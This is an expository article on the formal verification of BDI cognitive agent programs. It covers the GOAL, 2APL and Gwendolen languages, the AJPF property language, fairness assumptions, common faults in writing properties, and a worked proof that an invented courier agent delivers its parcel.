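# Formal verification and model checking of cognitive agent programs

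## Cognitive agent programs and the means of verifying them

A cognitive agent program is a computer program that chooses its actions by applying rules to explicitly stored beliefs and goals. Formally verifying one means showing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive automatic search, that every possible execution has a stated property, for example that a delivery robot never sets off without its parcel. Research on software agents dates from the 1980s, and most languages for writing cognitive agents are based on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model of agency. In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) describe beliefs as the information an agent holds about itself and its surroundings, desires (or goals) as its long-term aims, and intentions as the goals it is currently acting on.

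Dennis and colleagues list air-traffic control, spacecraft and health care among the fields where engineers have used agents. In all of these fields, a wrong decision loses money or does worse harm. Cognitive agent programs are also fairly well suited to verification, because they keep a larger system's decision-making in one place and store the reasons for each decision as data that a tool can inspect.

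### Beliefs, goals, rules and the reasoning cycle

Cognitive agent programs use psychological terms, such as belief and goal, that are defined in ordinary logic. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, defines an agent's mental state as a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩. The belief base Σ is a set of sentences, and the agent believes whatever follows logically from it. Γ is the goal base, and the agent has a sentence as a goal if Γ contains it. Σ must be consistent, as must each individual goal. No goal may follow from Σ, so an agent never pursues what it already believes to be true. Whatever a goal entails is also a goal, unless the agent already believes it.

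An agent can have contradictory goals, such as being at home and being at the movies, since it might reach one after the other. It can also regain a goal without any instruction to adopt it. For example, an agent whose goal is "door locked and lights off" has no separate goal of locking the door while it believes the door is locked, but that goal returns if it loses the belief. A proof that a goal stays gone has to rule this out.

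Negation needs similar care. A courier may lack the belief that the road is clear because it has no information about the road, which is different from believing that the road is not clear. The toolkit of Dennis and colleagues distinguishes the two, and a verifier who writes one in place of the other checks the wrong property.

An action rule pairs an action with a condition on the agent's mental state that determines when the agent may consider the action. The action can also have its own precondition, and the agent can perform it only when both hold. Hindriks (2009), in *Programming Rational Agents in GOAL*, gives a program that restacks seven lettered blocks on a table with two rules. One rule puts block X on block Y if the agent wants a tower with X on top of Y and believes that the tower from Y downwards already stands. The other moves X to the table if the agent wants a tower topped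 by X and does not yet have it. Whenever the stacking rule's condition holds, the table rule's condition holds too. The program may therefore move a block to the table even when the block could go straight to its final place, and a verifier has to account for this.

An agent runs its program by repeating a reasoning cycle in which it perceives, updates its mental state, selects an action and performs it. The details of the cycle depend on the language's operational semantics, the formal rules that define which steps a program can take from each state. These details matter because a property can hold at the end of every cycle but fail briefly in the middle of one. Dennis and colleagues let the developer of each language's interpreter decide at which points in the cycle the model checker registers a new state.

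### GOAL, 2APL and Gwendolen

GOAL (Goal-Oriented Agent Language) has no stored plans. The agent chooses again after every action, so its rules and current mental state determine everything that may happen next. Earlier languages such as AgentSpeak and 3APL treated a goal as a sequence of actions to carry out, while the logics for reasoning about agents treated it as a state to bring about. De Boer and colleagues blame this mismatch for the failure to apply those logics to actual programs, and they designed GOAL so that its goals describe states. A GOAL agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal has been achieved, a policy called blind commitment, unless the programmer includes an explicit action to drop it. When several rules apply, the agent may choose any of them, subject to weak fairness, which requires it to eventually select any action that remains continuously available from some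 point on. Proofs that a GOAL agent achieves anything depend on that assumption.

2APL combines declarative goals with explicit plans. Dastani (2008), in *2APL*, gives it rules that generate a plan for a goal, rules that respond to events, messages and procedure calls, and rules that repair a failed plan. A verifier must therefore handle larger states, which record half-executed plans and unprocessed events as well as beliefs and goals. In each cycle the agent executes the first action of every plan, so plans interleave unless the programmer marks one as atomic. A failed action stays at the front of its plan, and if no repair rule fits, the agent tries it again in the next cycle.

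*Gwendolen* (Dennis and Farwer) presents a language made to try out the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a set of Java classes for building agent interpreters that a model checker can explore. The language was not meant for practical programming. Gwendolen agents follow plans, which events can trigger and which have conditions on beliefs and goals. An agent's reasoning cycle has six stages: select an intention, find the applicable plans, choose one, execute the next item, perceive, and read messages. When an action that serves a goal fails, the agent registers a problem with that goal, and the programmer must supply a plan to handle it. Some parts of the language exist only to help verification. For example, the agent records the actions it has performed, so that one can check at least that it believes it has done something. The designers have since amended the language several times, and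 *Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) gives updated rules, so the original paper is a poor guide to the exact behaviour of later programs.

### A courier with four states

The following courier agent is an invented example, made for this text. Its one goal is "delivered", and it has three rules:

- **Pick.** If the agent has the goal "delivered" and believes that it is at the depot and is not holding the parcel, it may pick up the parcel.
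- **Move.** If it has the goal and believes that it is at the depot and is holding the parcel, it may move to the customer.
- **Drop.** If it has the goal and believes that it is at the customer's and is holding the parcel, it may drop the parcel.

Picking may fail, for example because the gripper slips, and then nothing changes. Moving and dropping always succeed, and for now the agent's beliefs are always true.

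| State | Beliefs | Goal | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0: parcel at depot | at depot, parcel not held | delivered | pick succeeds: to q1; pick fails: back to q0 |
| q1: held at depot | at depot, parcel held | delivered | move: to q2 |
| q2: held at customer | at customer, parcel held | delivered | drop: to q3 |
| q3: delivered | at customer, parcel delivered | none | no rule applies |

The agent no longer has the goal in q3 because, under blind commitment, the goal disappears in the same step that dropping the parcel gives the agent the belief "delivered". Allowing pick to fail goes slightly beyond the original GOAL, where an action's effect on the belief base is a mathematical function and so has at most one result.

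The table describes a transition system, meaning the set of states a program can reach and the steps between them. Dastani uses the same term for the rules that generate the steps. A run is a sequence of states that begins in the initial state and follows the transitions. Dastani allows finite runs, while de Boer and colleagues make every run infinite by adding idle steps, in which the agent considers a rule it cannot apply and nothing changes.

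We let the courier idle for ever once it reaches q3, because infinite runs simplify the definitions below. We can ignore idle steps in the other states, since they only repeat a state and fairness prevents them from continuing for ever. The courier then has one run for each number of failed picks, in which it repeats q0 after each failure, then passes through q1 and q2 and stays in q3 for ever. It also has a run that stays in q0 for ever. Weak fairness does not exclude this run, because the agent keeps selecting the pick, and the assumption constrains only the agent's choice of rules, not the gripper.

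### What one can claim about a run

Verifiers state properties of runs with temporal operators. "Always φ", written □φ, holds at a point in a run if φ is true at that point and at every later one. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, holds if φ is true at that point or at some later one. Either operator can be defined using the other, since ◇φ is equivalent to ¬□¬φ. A program has a property if the property holds on all the program's runs.

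"φ until ψ" has a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds on a run exactly when ψ becomes true at some point and φ is true at every point before it. The weak version also holds if ψ never becomes true and φ is always true. De Boer and colleagues use the weak version and define □φ as "φ until false", which no run could satisfy under the strong version.

The choice between weak and strong until can change the result of verification. For example, a formula might state that the courier keeps its goal until it believes the parcel has been delivered. On the run that stays in q0, the courier keeps the goal but never forms the belief, so the formula holds for the courier under weak until and fails under strong until. Anyone who copies a formula from a paper into a tool should check which version each one uses.

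A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens. "The courier is never at the customer's with the parcel neither held nor delivered" is one, and it holds in all four states. A finite piece of a run is enough to show that a program violates a safety property, because the bad thing happens at some definite step. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as ◇delivered. The courier violates this property in the run that stays in q0. The evidence has to be the whole infinite run, because after any number of failed picks the next one might still succeed. A tool can write this run down compactly as a loop.

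### Testing, model checking and theorem proving

Testing means running the program on selected cases and observing what it does. Dennis and colleagues call it fast but generally not exhaustive, so it cannot guarantee that a property holds throughout a system. If the courier's gripper fails one time in ten, independently each time, the chance of ten failures in a row is one in ten billion. A thousand trials would almost certainly all end in delivery, and no finite trial could show the endless run.

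Testing is even weaker for agent programs, because the program leaves some choices to the interpreter. de Boer and colleagues illustrate GOAL with a shopping agent that must buy two books online. The program does not specify which book the agent looks for first or whether it pays for them together. An interpreter might fix the order arbitrarily, and tests run on it would then never cover the other orders, though the program allows them and a later interpreter might follow them.

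Model checking is an automatic, exhaustive search of the transition system. The tool takes a finite description of the system and a property, and looks for a run on which the property is false. If there is one, the tool returns it as a counterexample; if the search finishes without finding one, the property holds on every run. Given the courier and ◇delivered, a model checker would return the loop at q0, however improbable that run is. According to Dennis and colleagues, the method takes a lot of time and memory but does not usually require a specialist. This is their judgement as builders of a model checker rather than a measurement, and they admit that their own system is relatively slow. The judgement also covers only running the search; someone still has to write the property correctly, which is easy to get wrong, as the two versions of "until" show.

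Theorem proving derives the property from the program's rules by logical inference. It also covers every run, and it can handle cases that an exhaustive search cannot, such as a courier with any number of parcels. A model checker would have to check each number of parcels separately and would never finish. de Boer and colleagues add that the number of runs grows exponentially with the size of a program, while their proofs work from the program text without going through the runs. Dennis and colleagues say that theorem proving takes deep knowledge of mathematical structures, is usually only partly automatic, and is often very costly because generally only experts can do it.

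A failed proof also gives less information than a counterexample. Someone trying to prove ◇delivered for the courier would get stuck at q0 and have to work out whether the property was false or the proof merely clumsy. To complete the proof, they would have to assume that a pick the agent keeps trying eventually succeeds. A user of a model checker would have to add the same assumption to verify the property. With either method, the guarantee then covers only grippers that satisfy the assumption.

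### Reasons as well as actions

For most software, it is enough to show what the program does. Dennis and colleagues hold that for an agent, one must also verify why it chose a course of action, in terms of its beliefs and intentions. Fisher (2015) argues similarly in *Verifiable Autonomy* that it is not enough for a system to make its own decisions without human intervention, because "we need to know why" and a rational agent must have explicit reasons for its choices.

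Suppose the courier's location sensor is sometimes wrong. No program can then guarantee that the parcel reaches the right door, but a program can still guarantee that the agent never drops the parcel unless it believes it is at the customer's. A second courier might instead drop the parcel after one successful pick and one move, whatever it believes about its position. Both will sometimes deliver to the wrong address, and someone watching could not tell them apart. A check on their beliefs can, because the second courier will drop the parcel even when its sensor reports that it is not at the customer's address. That is a fault in its decision-making, while the first courier's mistakes come from its sensor.

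Such a check shows that the agent held the belief whenever it dropped the parcel, but the belief may not have influenced the choice. Explicit rules narrow this gap, because the agent could select the action only if the rule's condition held, and anyone can read that condition in the program. It also helps if "believes" means the same in the property as in the program. Dennis and Farwer arrange this by using a single definition of logical consequence to decide both whether a Gwendolen plan applies and whether the agent satisfies the property being verified.

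## Stating the properties an agent must satisfy

Tools can check only properties written in a formal language, and for agents that language must cover beliefs and goals as well as time. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), the model checker for programs run by AIL interpreters, uses the property specification language (PSL). PSL combines temporal operators such as □ and ◇ with operators that refer to an agent's mental state, its actions and its environment.

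### The property specification language

Dennis and colleagues build PSL formulas from five basic forms. In each, ag is the name of an agent and f is a single statement without variables, such as "at the customer's".

| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| B(ag, f) | f follows from the agent's beliefs, by the agent language's own definition of consequence |
| G(ag, f) | f is in the agent's set of goals |
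| A(ag, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, and ag performed it |
| I(ag, f) | f is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment |

Verifiers combine these forms using "not", "or", strong until (U) and release (R), and can derive "and", "if … then", □ and ◇ from these. In standard temporal logic, φ R ψ means that ψ stays true up to and including the moment φ becomes true, or forever if φ never does. Dennis and colleagues' definition reverses φ and ψ, although they call their semantics standard and AJPF's output uses the usual order. It is therefore safer to use □ and ◇ where they suffice.

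PSL has no operator for "in the next state". Dennis, Fisher and Webster explain in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* that it is often unclear what should count as the next step of a BDI program, and that omitting the operator simplifies the checking algorithm.

The rule that the courier never drops the parcel unless it believes it is at the customer's becomes □(A(courier, drop) → B(courier, at_customer)). The operator A refers to a completed action, so this formula tests the belief after the drop. That works for this rule, but □(A(courier, drop) → B(courier, held)) fails, because by then the courier is no longer holding the parcel. Later versions of PSL have an operator ID for "intends to perform the action". *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) includes it in its account of the language. A verifier can use ID to test what the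 agent believes before it acts, provided the tool checks the property while the intention still exists. The formulas below omit the agent's name where there is only one agent.

### Why the operators are shallow

Dennis and colleagues call PSL relatively "shallow" because an agent operator cannot contain another agent operator. PSL therefore cannot express that the courier believes that the customer believes the parcel has arrived. An agent operator cannot contain temporal operators either, so PSL can express "eventually the courier believes it has delivered" but not "the courier believes it will eventually deliver".

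The reason is that agent languages typically do not implement a full logic of belief. PSL's operators work like special predicates, and the tool looks in the agent's data to check whether they are true. A programmer can partly get round the limit by giving the courier a belief such as told(customer, delivered), which PSL properties can include like any other, but the tool will not infer from it that the customer believes anything. Protocols that depend on what one agent knows about another's knowledge need a different checker, such as the one Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015) present in *MCMAS*, which handles properties about agents' knowledge and strategies.

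### Truth on one run and on all runs

In a set of Cambridge lecture slides, Gordon defines the truth of a temporal formula first on a single run and then for a whole program. A formula without temporal operators is true on a run if it is true in the run's first state, and ¬φ is true on a run if φ is not. A program satisfies a formula if the formula is true on every run that starts in an initial state.

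On any single run, either ◇B(delivered), "eventually believes delivered", or its negation, □¬B(delivered), "never believes delivered", is true. The courier program satisfies neither property. The first fails on the endless run of failed picks. The second fails because the first pick may succeed, and the courier then believes "delivered" three steps after the start. A failed check therefore does not establish the opposite property. Dennis and colleagues include the words "in all runs" in their definition of until, which, read literally, would make the second property true because the first fails. Defining truth on one run first avoids this problem.

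### Assuming that outcomes are fair

To prove ◇B(delivered), a verifier has to exclude the endless run, which weak fairness does not do. The verifier needs an assumption about outcomes: if the agent tries the pick infinitely often, the pick succeeds infinitely often. "Infinitely often" is written □◇, because at every point of the run there must be another occurrence still to come. If "try" marks an attempted pick and "success" a successful one, the property to check is:

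(□◇try → □◇success) → ◇B(delivered)

On the endless run the courier keeps trying and never succeeds, so the assumption in brackets is false and the run no longer counts against the program. On every other run the courier makes only finitely many attempts, so the assumption is true, and the courier comes to believe it has delivered. The program now satisfies the property, provided the environment model records attempts and successes so that a formula can refer to them.

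*Property Logic*, LIP6's manual page for another model checker, also treats fairness as a condition within the property. Dennis, Fisher and Webster used the same form for an agent that leads a group of satellites. They assumed that once the leader had told a satellite its position, the leader would eventually believe the satellite was maintaining that position. Under that assumption, they checked that the leader never believed something bad had happened.

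A fairness assumption doesn't limit the number of attempts, so the courier could fail a million times before it succeeds. The assumption is also false if the gripper's motor has burnt out, because every attempt will then fail.

### Belief and fact

If the courier's location sensor is wrong and the courier leaves the parcel next door, B(delivered) is true but P(delivered) is false. Even P(delivered) describes only the environment model, which in AJPF is normally a Java program used in place of the physical world.

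Dennis, Fisher and Webster measured the gap between what an agent believes and what is true, using a simulated unmanned aircraft whose radar is 90% reliable. The agent makes an evasive manoeuvre when it believes there will be a collision. They exported the model to PRISM, a model checker for systems with probabilities, which gave a probability of 0.9 that the aircraft evades when a collision is in prospect. This matches the radar reliability they had put into the model, and they took this match as evidence that the export worked. The agent always responds correctly when it believes there will be a collision, so all the failures come from the radar.

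A verifier who wants to judge an agent's decisions should check the agent's beliefs. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, recommend this, particularly for asking whether an agent would decide as a human operator would, given the same sensor information. The verifier then doesn't need a detailed model of the physical world, but the guarantee covers only the system's decisions, not their effects. Anyone responsible for whether parcels arrive must check that they actually do, which requires a model of how the sensors and gripper fail.

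An explicit assumption about the sensors can connect belief to fact, but liveness and safety properties need different assumptions. For liveness, if the courier eventually believes that the parcel is delivered, and its sensor gives no false reports of delivery that would make this belief false, then the parcel is eventually delivered. For safety, if the courier never believes that the parcel is lost, we can conclude that it is never lost only if the sensor detects every loss, so that the courier would notice it.

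### What counts as having a goal

In GOAL, an agent's goals include those consequences of its stored goals that it does not yet believe. By default, AJPF only tests whether f is in the agent's set of goals. AIL agents do not store this set directly, so the toolkit derives it from the goals their current intentions commit them to. For example, an agent that believes the door is unlocked and whose only stored goal is "door locked and lights off" also has the goal "door locked" in GOAL's logic. It would not have that goal under AJPF's membership test unless the interpreter stored it separately.

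The difference affects which properties are worth checking. The formula □(G(delivered) → ¬B(delivered)) means that the courier never has a goal it believes achieved. Every GOAL program satisfies it, because GOAL removes a goal once the agent believes it achieved. In a language that leaves goal removal to the programmer, checking the same formula can reveal a bug. Similarly, if a program can also drop goals in other ways, a goal's disappearance does not show that the agent believes it has succeeded. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), which applies PSL to agents that take account of the organisation they belong to, notes that the meaning of the operators depends on the system under verification. A verifier should find out how the interpreter computes G before using it in a property.

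### Linear time, branching time and probability

PSL is a linear-time language, so each formula is true or false of a single run, and the program must satisfy it on every run. The courier fails the linear-time property ◇B(delivered).

A branching-time logic can also refer to the runs that are still possible from a given state. The best known is CTL (computation tree logic), which puts ∀ ("on every run from here") or ∃ ("on some run from here") before each temporal operator. The CTL property ∀□∃◇B(delivered), which tools usually write as AG EF, means that whatever has happened so far, the courier can still come to believe it has delivered the parcel. The courier satisfies this property because the next pick may succeed after any number of failures, but a courier that could lose the parcel permanently would not.

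No linear-time formula expresses this CTL property. A courier whose pick always fails has only one run, the endless one, which is also a run of the original courier. This broken courier therefore satisfies every linear-time formula that the original satisfies, but it violates the CTL property because it can never deliver.

PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) lets a verifier check how likely an outcome is. Suppose again that each pick independently fails one time in ten. The courier then satisfies P≥1[◇B(delivered)], where P stands for probability, not percept. The chance of n failures in a row is 0.1ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so a run in which the pick fails forever has probability zero. The same is true for any fixed chance of success above zero, so the verifier needs the exact figure only when there is a deadline. To deliver within five steps, the courier must succeed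 with one of its first three picks, because moving and dropping take two more steps. The probability of delivering in time is therefore 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999.

AJPF itself can check only linear-time properties, so Dennis, Fisher and Webster exported the aircraft model to PRISM. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes a similar approach for single-agent GOAL programs, using either PRISM or Storm, another probabilistic checker.

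### Common faults in writing properties

A common mistake is putting a negation in the wrong place. □¬B(bad) means that the agent never believes something bad has happened, and an agent with no means of detecting bad events satisfies this automatically. □B(¬bad) means that the agent always believes nothing bad has happened, and an agent with no information does not satisfy it. Dennis and colleagues (2013) print the second formula but explain it in words that fit the first. Their definition of PSL allows only the first, because B cannot contain a negation. A verifier who wants the second has to give the agent a separate belief, such as "safe".

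Another mistake is to leave out the □ at the front of a conditional, which then tests its condition only in the first state of a run. In the aircraft study, Dennis and colleagues checked a property in AJPF that they describe as meaning that if the aircraft came to believe there would be a collision, it would eventually evade. The printed formula is B(collision) → ◇A(evade). The aircraft starts without that belief, so the formula is true immediately, and it would be true even if the aircraft never evaded anything. The formula that matches the description is □(B(collision) → ◇A(evade)).

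*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating verified properties into natural language, so that people without formal training can compare them with the requirements. An accurate translation would expose both of these faults, but not a vacuous property, meaning a conditional that passes because its condition never arises. The courier has no rule for returning parcels, yet it satisfies □(B(damaged) → ◇B(returned)), "whenever it believes the parcel is damaged, it eventually believes it has returned it", because it never believes that a parcel is damaged. To detect this, a verifier can also check □¬B(damaged). If the conditional is not vacuous, this check fails, and the counterexample is a run on which the condition arises.

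Fernandes and colleagues verified a property of an agent that drives a taxi around a grid. When a crash is unavoidable, the agent must choose an obstacle that would cause low damage if there is one, and otherwise one that would cause moderate damage. A crash counts as unavoidable only when three obstacles surround the taxi, so the property needs a test that this happens in the environment used for checking. If it never happened, an agent that chose at random would also satisfy the property. The two halves of the property need separate tests, since the second applies only when no low-damage obstacle is available.

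An assumption can also make a property vacuous. For example, someone might shorten the courier's fairness assumption to □◇success, "the pick succeeds infinitely often". The courier has one parcel and picks it up at most once, so the assumption is false on every run, and any property conditional on it passes. To detect this, a verifier can replace the property's conclusion with "false" and run the check again. If the new property also passes, the assumption is false on every run.

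## Proving a GOAL agent correct in its verification logic

De Boer and colleagues supply a logic for proving properties of a GOAL program from its rules. The lower layer of the logic describes what a single action does to the agent's mental state, and the upper layer turns those descriptions into claims about whole runs. GOAL takes much of its design from UNITY, Chandy and Misra's language for concurrent programs. In both languages, a program is a set of actions with no fixed order, and proofs about it do not rely on any order.

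### Beliefs, goals and commitment

The logic's basic formulas are Bφ, "the agent believes φ", and Gφ, "the agent has φ as a goal", where φ is a sentence of propositional logic. Bφ is true when φ follows from the belief base Σ, and Gφ when the goal base Γ contains φ. GOAL's conditions on mental states give three laws that the proofs keep using:

- ¬B(false): the agent's beliefs are consistent.
- Bφ → ¬Gφ: the agent never has a goal that it believes achieved.
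- If φ entails ψ, then ¬Bψ → (Gφ → Gψ): whatever a goal entails is also a goal, unless the agent already believes it.

An action changes beliefs first and goals second. The programmer specifies a function T, where T(a, Σ) is the belief base that results from performing action a with belief base Σ. If T gives no result, the action is not enabled, meaning that the agent cannot perform it. Blind commitment then removes every goal that the agent has come to believe, which gives the new mental state:

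M(a, ⟨Σ, Γ⟩) = ⟨T(a, Σ), Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ : T(a, Σ) entails ψ}⟩

Two built-in actions change goals directly. The action adopt(φ) adds φ as a goal if φ is consistent and the agent does not believe it, and drop(φ) removes every goal that entails φ.

The definition of M has a gap, because M only removes goals. When the agent that wants "door locked and lights off" stops believing that the door is locked, the third law requires "door locked" to become a goal again, but M does not put it back. An implementation has to restore such goals after each update.

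### What a single action does

The Hoare triple {φ} a {ψ} means that if φ is true when the agent attempts action a, then ψ is true afterwards. If a is not enabled, the attempt is an idle step that leaves the mental state unchanged, so ψ must already be true. The triple {¬B(held)} pick {B(held)} is false if the courier can ever be somewhere it cannot pick, because attempting the pick there leaves it without the belief. A triple that describes a change is therefore true only if the action is enabled whenever the precondition is true.

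GOAL agents perform actions through action rules, which have the form c → do(a), "if c is true, the agent may do a". The logic derives a triple for an action rule as follows:

From {φ ∧ c} a {ψ} and (φ ∧ ¬c) → ψ, conclude {φ} c → do(a) {ψ}.

If the condition c is true, the action must bring about ψ. If c is false, nothing happens, so ψ must already be true. De Boer and colleagues swap φ and ψ in the second premise in their formal summary of the system, but they give and use the version above elsewhere in the paper. The swapped version is unsound because, for an action rule whose condition is always false, it would let a verifier derive {true} b {false}, meaning that a contradiction holds after a step in which nothing happens.

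The courier proof below also uses these proof rules, in which a is an action and b an action rule:

| Proof rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence of goals | {Gφ} a {Bφ ∨ Gφ} | Unless the action drops the goal, the agent keeps it or believes it achieved |
| Infeasible action | If φ → ¬enabled(a), then {φ} a {φ} | Attempting an action that is not enabled changes nothing |
| Consequence | From φ′ → φ, {φ} a {ψ} and ψ → ψ′, conclude {φ′} a {ψ′} | One may assume more beforehand or claim less afterwards |
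| Conjunction | From {φ₁} b {ψ₁} and {φ₂} b {ψ₂}, conclude {φ₁ ∧ φ₂} b {ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂} | Two true triples hold together |
| Disjunction | From {φ₁} b {ψ} and {φ₂} b {ψ}, conclude {φ₁ ∨ φ₂} b {ψ} | One may prove a triple case by case |

The paper makes an exception to the persistence rule only for drop(φ), but by its own definition drop(true) removes every goal. The exception has to cover any drop(χ) where φ entails χ.

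The programmer must specify everything else about the actions, namely when each one is enabled, what it changes and what it leaves unchanged. Statements about what an action leaves unchanged are called frame axioms. For example, {¬B(delivered)} move {¬B(delivered)} means that moving does not make the courier believe it has delivered the parcel. The programmer only has to describe effects on beliefs, because the persistence rule covers the goals.

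### From single actions to whole runs

A run in this logic is an infinite sequence in which a scheduler selects one action rule at each step. The scheduler may select a rule that cannot act, and then the step is idle. The fairness assumption is that the scheduler selects every action rule infinitely often. Three operators describe progress along such a run:

- φ unless ψ means φ → (φ until ψ), with the weak until. Once φ is true, it stays true until ψ becomes true, which may never happen.
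- φ ensures ψ means (φ unless ψ) ∧ (φ → ◇ψ), so ψ must eventually become true.
- φ ↦ ψ, "φ leads to ψ", also promises that ψ will eventually be true, but φ need not last until then.

Two theorems reduce the first two operators to triples. A program satisfies φ unless ψ if and only if every action rule b satisfies {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ}. It satisfies φ ensures ψ if, in addition, at least one action rule satisfies {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {ψ}.

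To see why the second theorem holds, suppose φ is true and ψ never becomes true. No action rule can make φ false without making ψ true, so φ ∧ ¬ψ stays true forever. But a fair scheduler eventually selects the one helpful rule, and ψ is true afterwards by that rule's triple, which contradicts the supposition.

The verifier then combines the results. If φ ensures ψ, then φ ↦ ψ. If φ ↦ χ and χ ↦ ψ, then φ ↦ ψ. If several conditions each lead to ψ, so does their disjunction. When no single action rule helps in every case, the verifier can split φ into cases, find a helpful rule for each, and use this last step to join the results.

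A special case of "unless" gives invariants. If φ unless false holds, φ stays true once it is true, so if φ is true at the start, it is true throughout every run.

De Boer and colleagues point out that a completed proof applies to any interpreter that schedules fairly. It does not cover an interpreter that always takes the first applicable rule in the program, since that interpreter might never apply a later rule.

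### A proof that the courier delivers

Assume for now that picking always succeeds. In the logic, the courier's program consists of three action rules:

- G(delivered) ∧ B(depot ∧ ¬held) → do(pick)
- G(delivered) ∧ B(depot ∧ held) → do(move)
- G(delivered) ∧ B(customer ∧ held) → do(drop)

It is convenient to name the three stages before delivery:

- waiting = B(depot ∧ ¬held) ∧ G(delivered)
- loaded = B(depot ∧ held) ∧ G(delivered)
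- arrived = B(customer ∧ held) ∧ G(delivered)

The programmer supplies these axioms about the actions:

1. {B(depot ∧ ¬held)} pick {B(depot ∧ held)}
2. {B(depot ∧ held)} move {B(customer ∧ held)}
3. {B(customer ∧ held)} drop {B(delivered)}
4. {¬B(delivered)} a {¬B(delivered)}, where a is pick or move
5. {B¬(depot ∧ customer)} a {B¬(depot ∧ customer)}, where a is any of the three actions

The claim to prove is waiting ↦ B(delivered).

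The courier initially believes that it cannot be at the depot and at the customer's at the same time. By axiom 5, no action removes this belief, and an action rule whose condition is false changes nothing. All three action rules therefore preserve the belief, so it is an invariant.

**Waiting ensures loaded.** The pick rule's condition is true in this stage. By axiom 1, the courier believes after the pick that it is at the depot and holding the parcel. By persistence, it either still has the goal or believes it has delivered. It had the goal before the pick, so by the second law it did not believe "delivered" then, and by axiom 4 it does not believe it now. It therefore still has the goal, which establishes {waiting} b {loaded} for the pick rule. The move and drop rules both require the courier to believe that it is holding the parcel. A waiting courier believes the opposite, and its beliefs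 are consistent, so neither rule can be applied and the courier goes on waiting. Every action rule thus preserves "waiting" or establishes "loaded", and the pick rule does the latter.

**Loaded ensures arrived.** The argument for the move rule is the same, with axiom 2 in place of axiom 1. The pick rule cannot apply, because it requires the belief that the parcel is not held. The drop rule requires the courier to believe it is at the customer's. "Loaded" alone does not exclude this, since a confused agent could believe it is in two places at once, so the proof needs the invariant to rule it out.

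**Arrived ensures B(delivered).** Axiom 3 gives the result for the drop rule. The pick rule cannot fire because the courier believes it is holding the parcel, and the invariant excludes the move rule.

Chaining the three steps gives waiting ↦ B(delivered). The courier starts out waiting, so ◇B(delivered) is true on every fair run. The three steps took nine triples, one per action rule for each step, and the invariant took three more. The proof needs fairness even though only one rule can act at a time, because an unfair scheduler could keep selecting the drop rule while the courier is at the depot, producing only idle steps.

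### When picking can fail

Now let the gripper slip sometimes, and let the courier notice when it does. Axiom 1 becomes weaker:

{B(depot ∧ ¬held)} pick {B(depot ∧ ¬held) ∨ B(depot ∧ held)}

Every action rule still satisfies {waiting} b {waiting ∨ loaded}, so "waiting unless loaded" still holds. But no action rule now satisfies {waiting} b {loaded}, so the first "ensures" step fails. The other two steps do not depend on picking succeeding, so they still hold.

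Fair scheduling cannot repair the first step, because the run that stays at the depot forever is also fair. In that run, the scheduler keeps selecting all three rules, two of them as idle steps. The verifier has to add an assumption about the gripper, and it is enough to assume waiting → ◇¬waiting, which means the courier does not wait forever. Together with "waiting unless loaded", this implies waiting → ◇loaded, and the rest of the old proof then applies.

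In this logic, the function T gives one result for each action and belief base, so a single pick cannot have two outcomes. A verifier might therefore split it into two actions, "pick and succeed" and "pick and fail", each with its own action rule, but this hides the assumption that a pick eventually succeeds. The original proof then holds because a fair scheduler must eventually select the successful pick. The fairness assumption was about the interpreter's choice of rules, but this encoding applies it to the hardware, so the verifier could prove that a courier delivers even if its gripper motor has burnt out.

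An unnoticed slip causes a different problem. Agents in this version of GOAL have no perception, and their beliefs change only as T prescribes. If the verifier keeps the original axiom 1 and the real gripper slips, the courier believes it is holding the parcel, drives off and ends up believing it has delivered it. The parcel is still at the depot, but the proof remains valid because its conclusion is B(delivered), meaning only that the courier believes the parcel has been delivered.

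### The shopping agent and its seventh step

The worked example of de Boer and colleagues is the agent that must buy two books online. It has four action rules:

- On the user's home page or the cart page, if it still wants a book, it may go to the shop's main page.
- On the main page, it may search for a wanted book that is not in the cart.
- On a wanted book's page, it may put the book in the cart.
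- If a wanted book is in the cart, it may pay, but the action of paying is enabled only on the cart page.

The property to prove is that an agent that starts on the home page with an empty cart and wants both books will eventually believe it has bought both. The proof first establishes that the agent never believes it is on two web pages at once, and that a wanted book stays in the cart until the agent has bought it. Seven "ensures" steps follow, in which the agent goes from the home page to the main page, finds one of the books, puts it in the cart, returns to the main page (with or without paying first), finds the other book, puts it in the cart and pays. The paper works through the first step and leaves the rest to the reader.

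The seventh step is false for the program as printed in the 2002 paper. Suppose both books are in the cart and the agent is on the cart page. It may pay, but it still has the goal of buying the books, so the first action rule also lets it go back to the main page. It can then do nothing more. It cannot search for either book because both are already in the cart, and it cannot pay because paying is enabled only on the cart page and no rule leads back there. This run is fair, and the agent never buys the books.

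The program fails the logic's own test at this step, which requires each action rule to keep the agent on the cart page or complete the purchase. The rule for going to the main page does neither. To repair the program, it is enough to let the agent go to the main page only for a wanted book that is not yet in the cart.

The fourth step, the return to the main page, also needs a correction. Its printed starting condition omits the requirement that the agent be on the cart page, so it also holds on the second book's page when the first book is in the cart and unpaid. Putting the second book in the cart then makes the condition false without taking the agent to the main page. The verifier can add "on the cart page" to the condition, since the third step already establishes it. With both corrections, all seven steps hold.

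The typical risk of a proof by hand is that a step goes unchecked. This is one reason to use a proof assistant such as Isabelle, which accepts a proof only when every step is present. Researchers have since formalised this logic in Isabelle.

### What the soundness and completeness theorems cover

A logic is sound if everything it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive everything that is true. De Boer and colleagues prove both properties for formulas about a single mental state, so the axioms derive such a formula if and only if it is true in all mental states. They prove the same after adding formulas about which actions are enabled.

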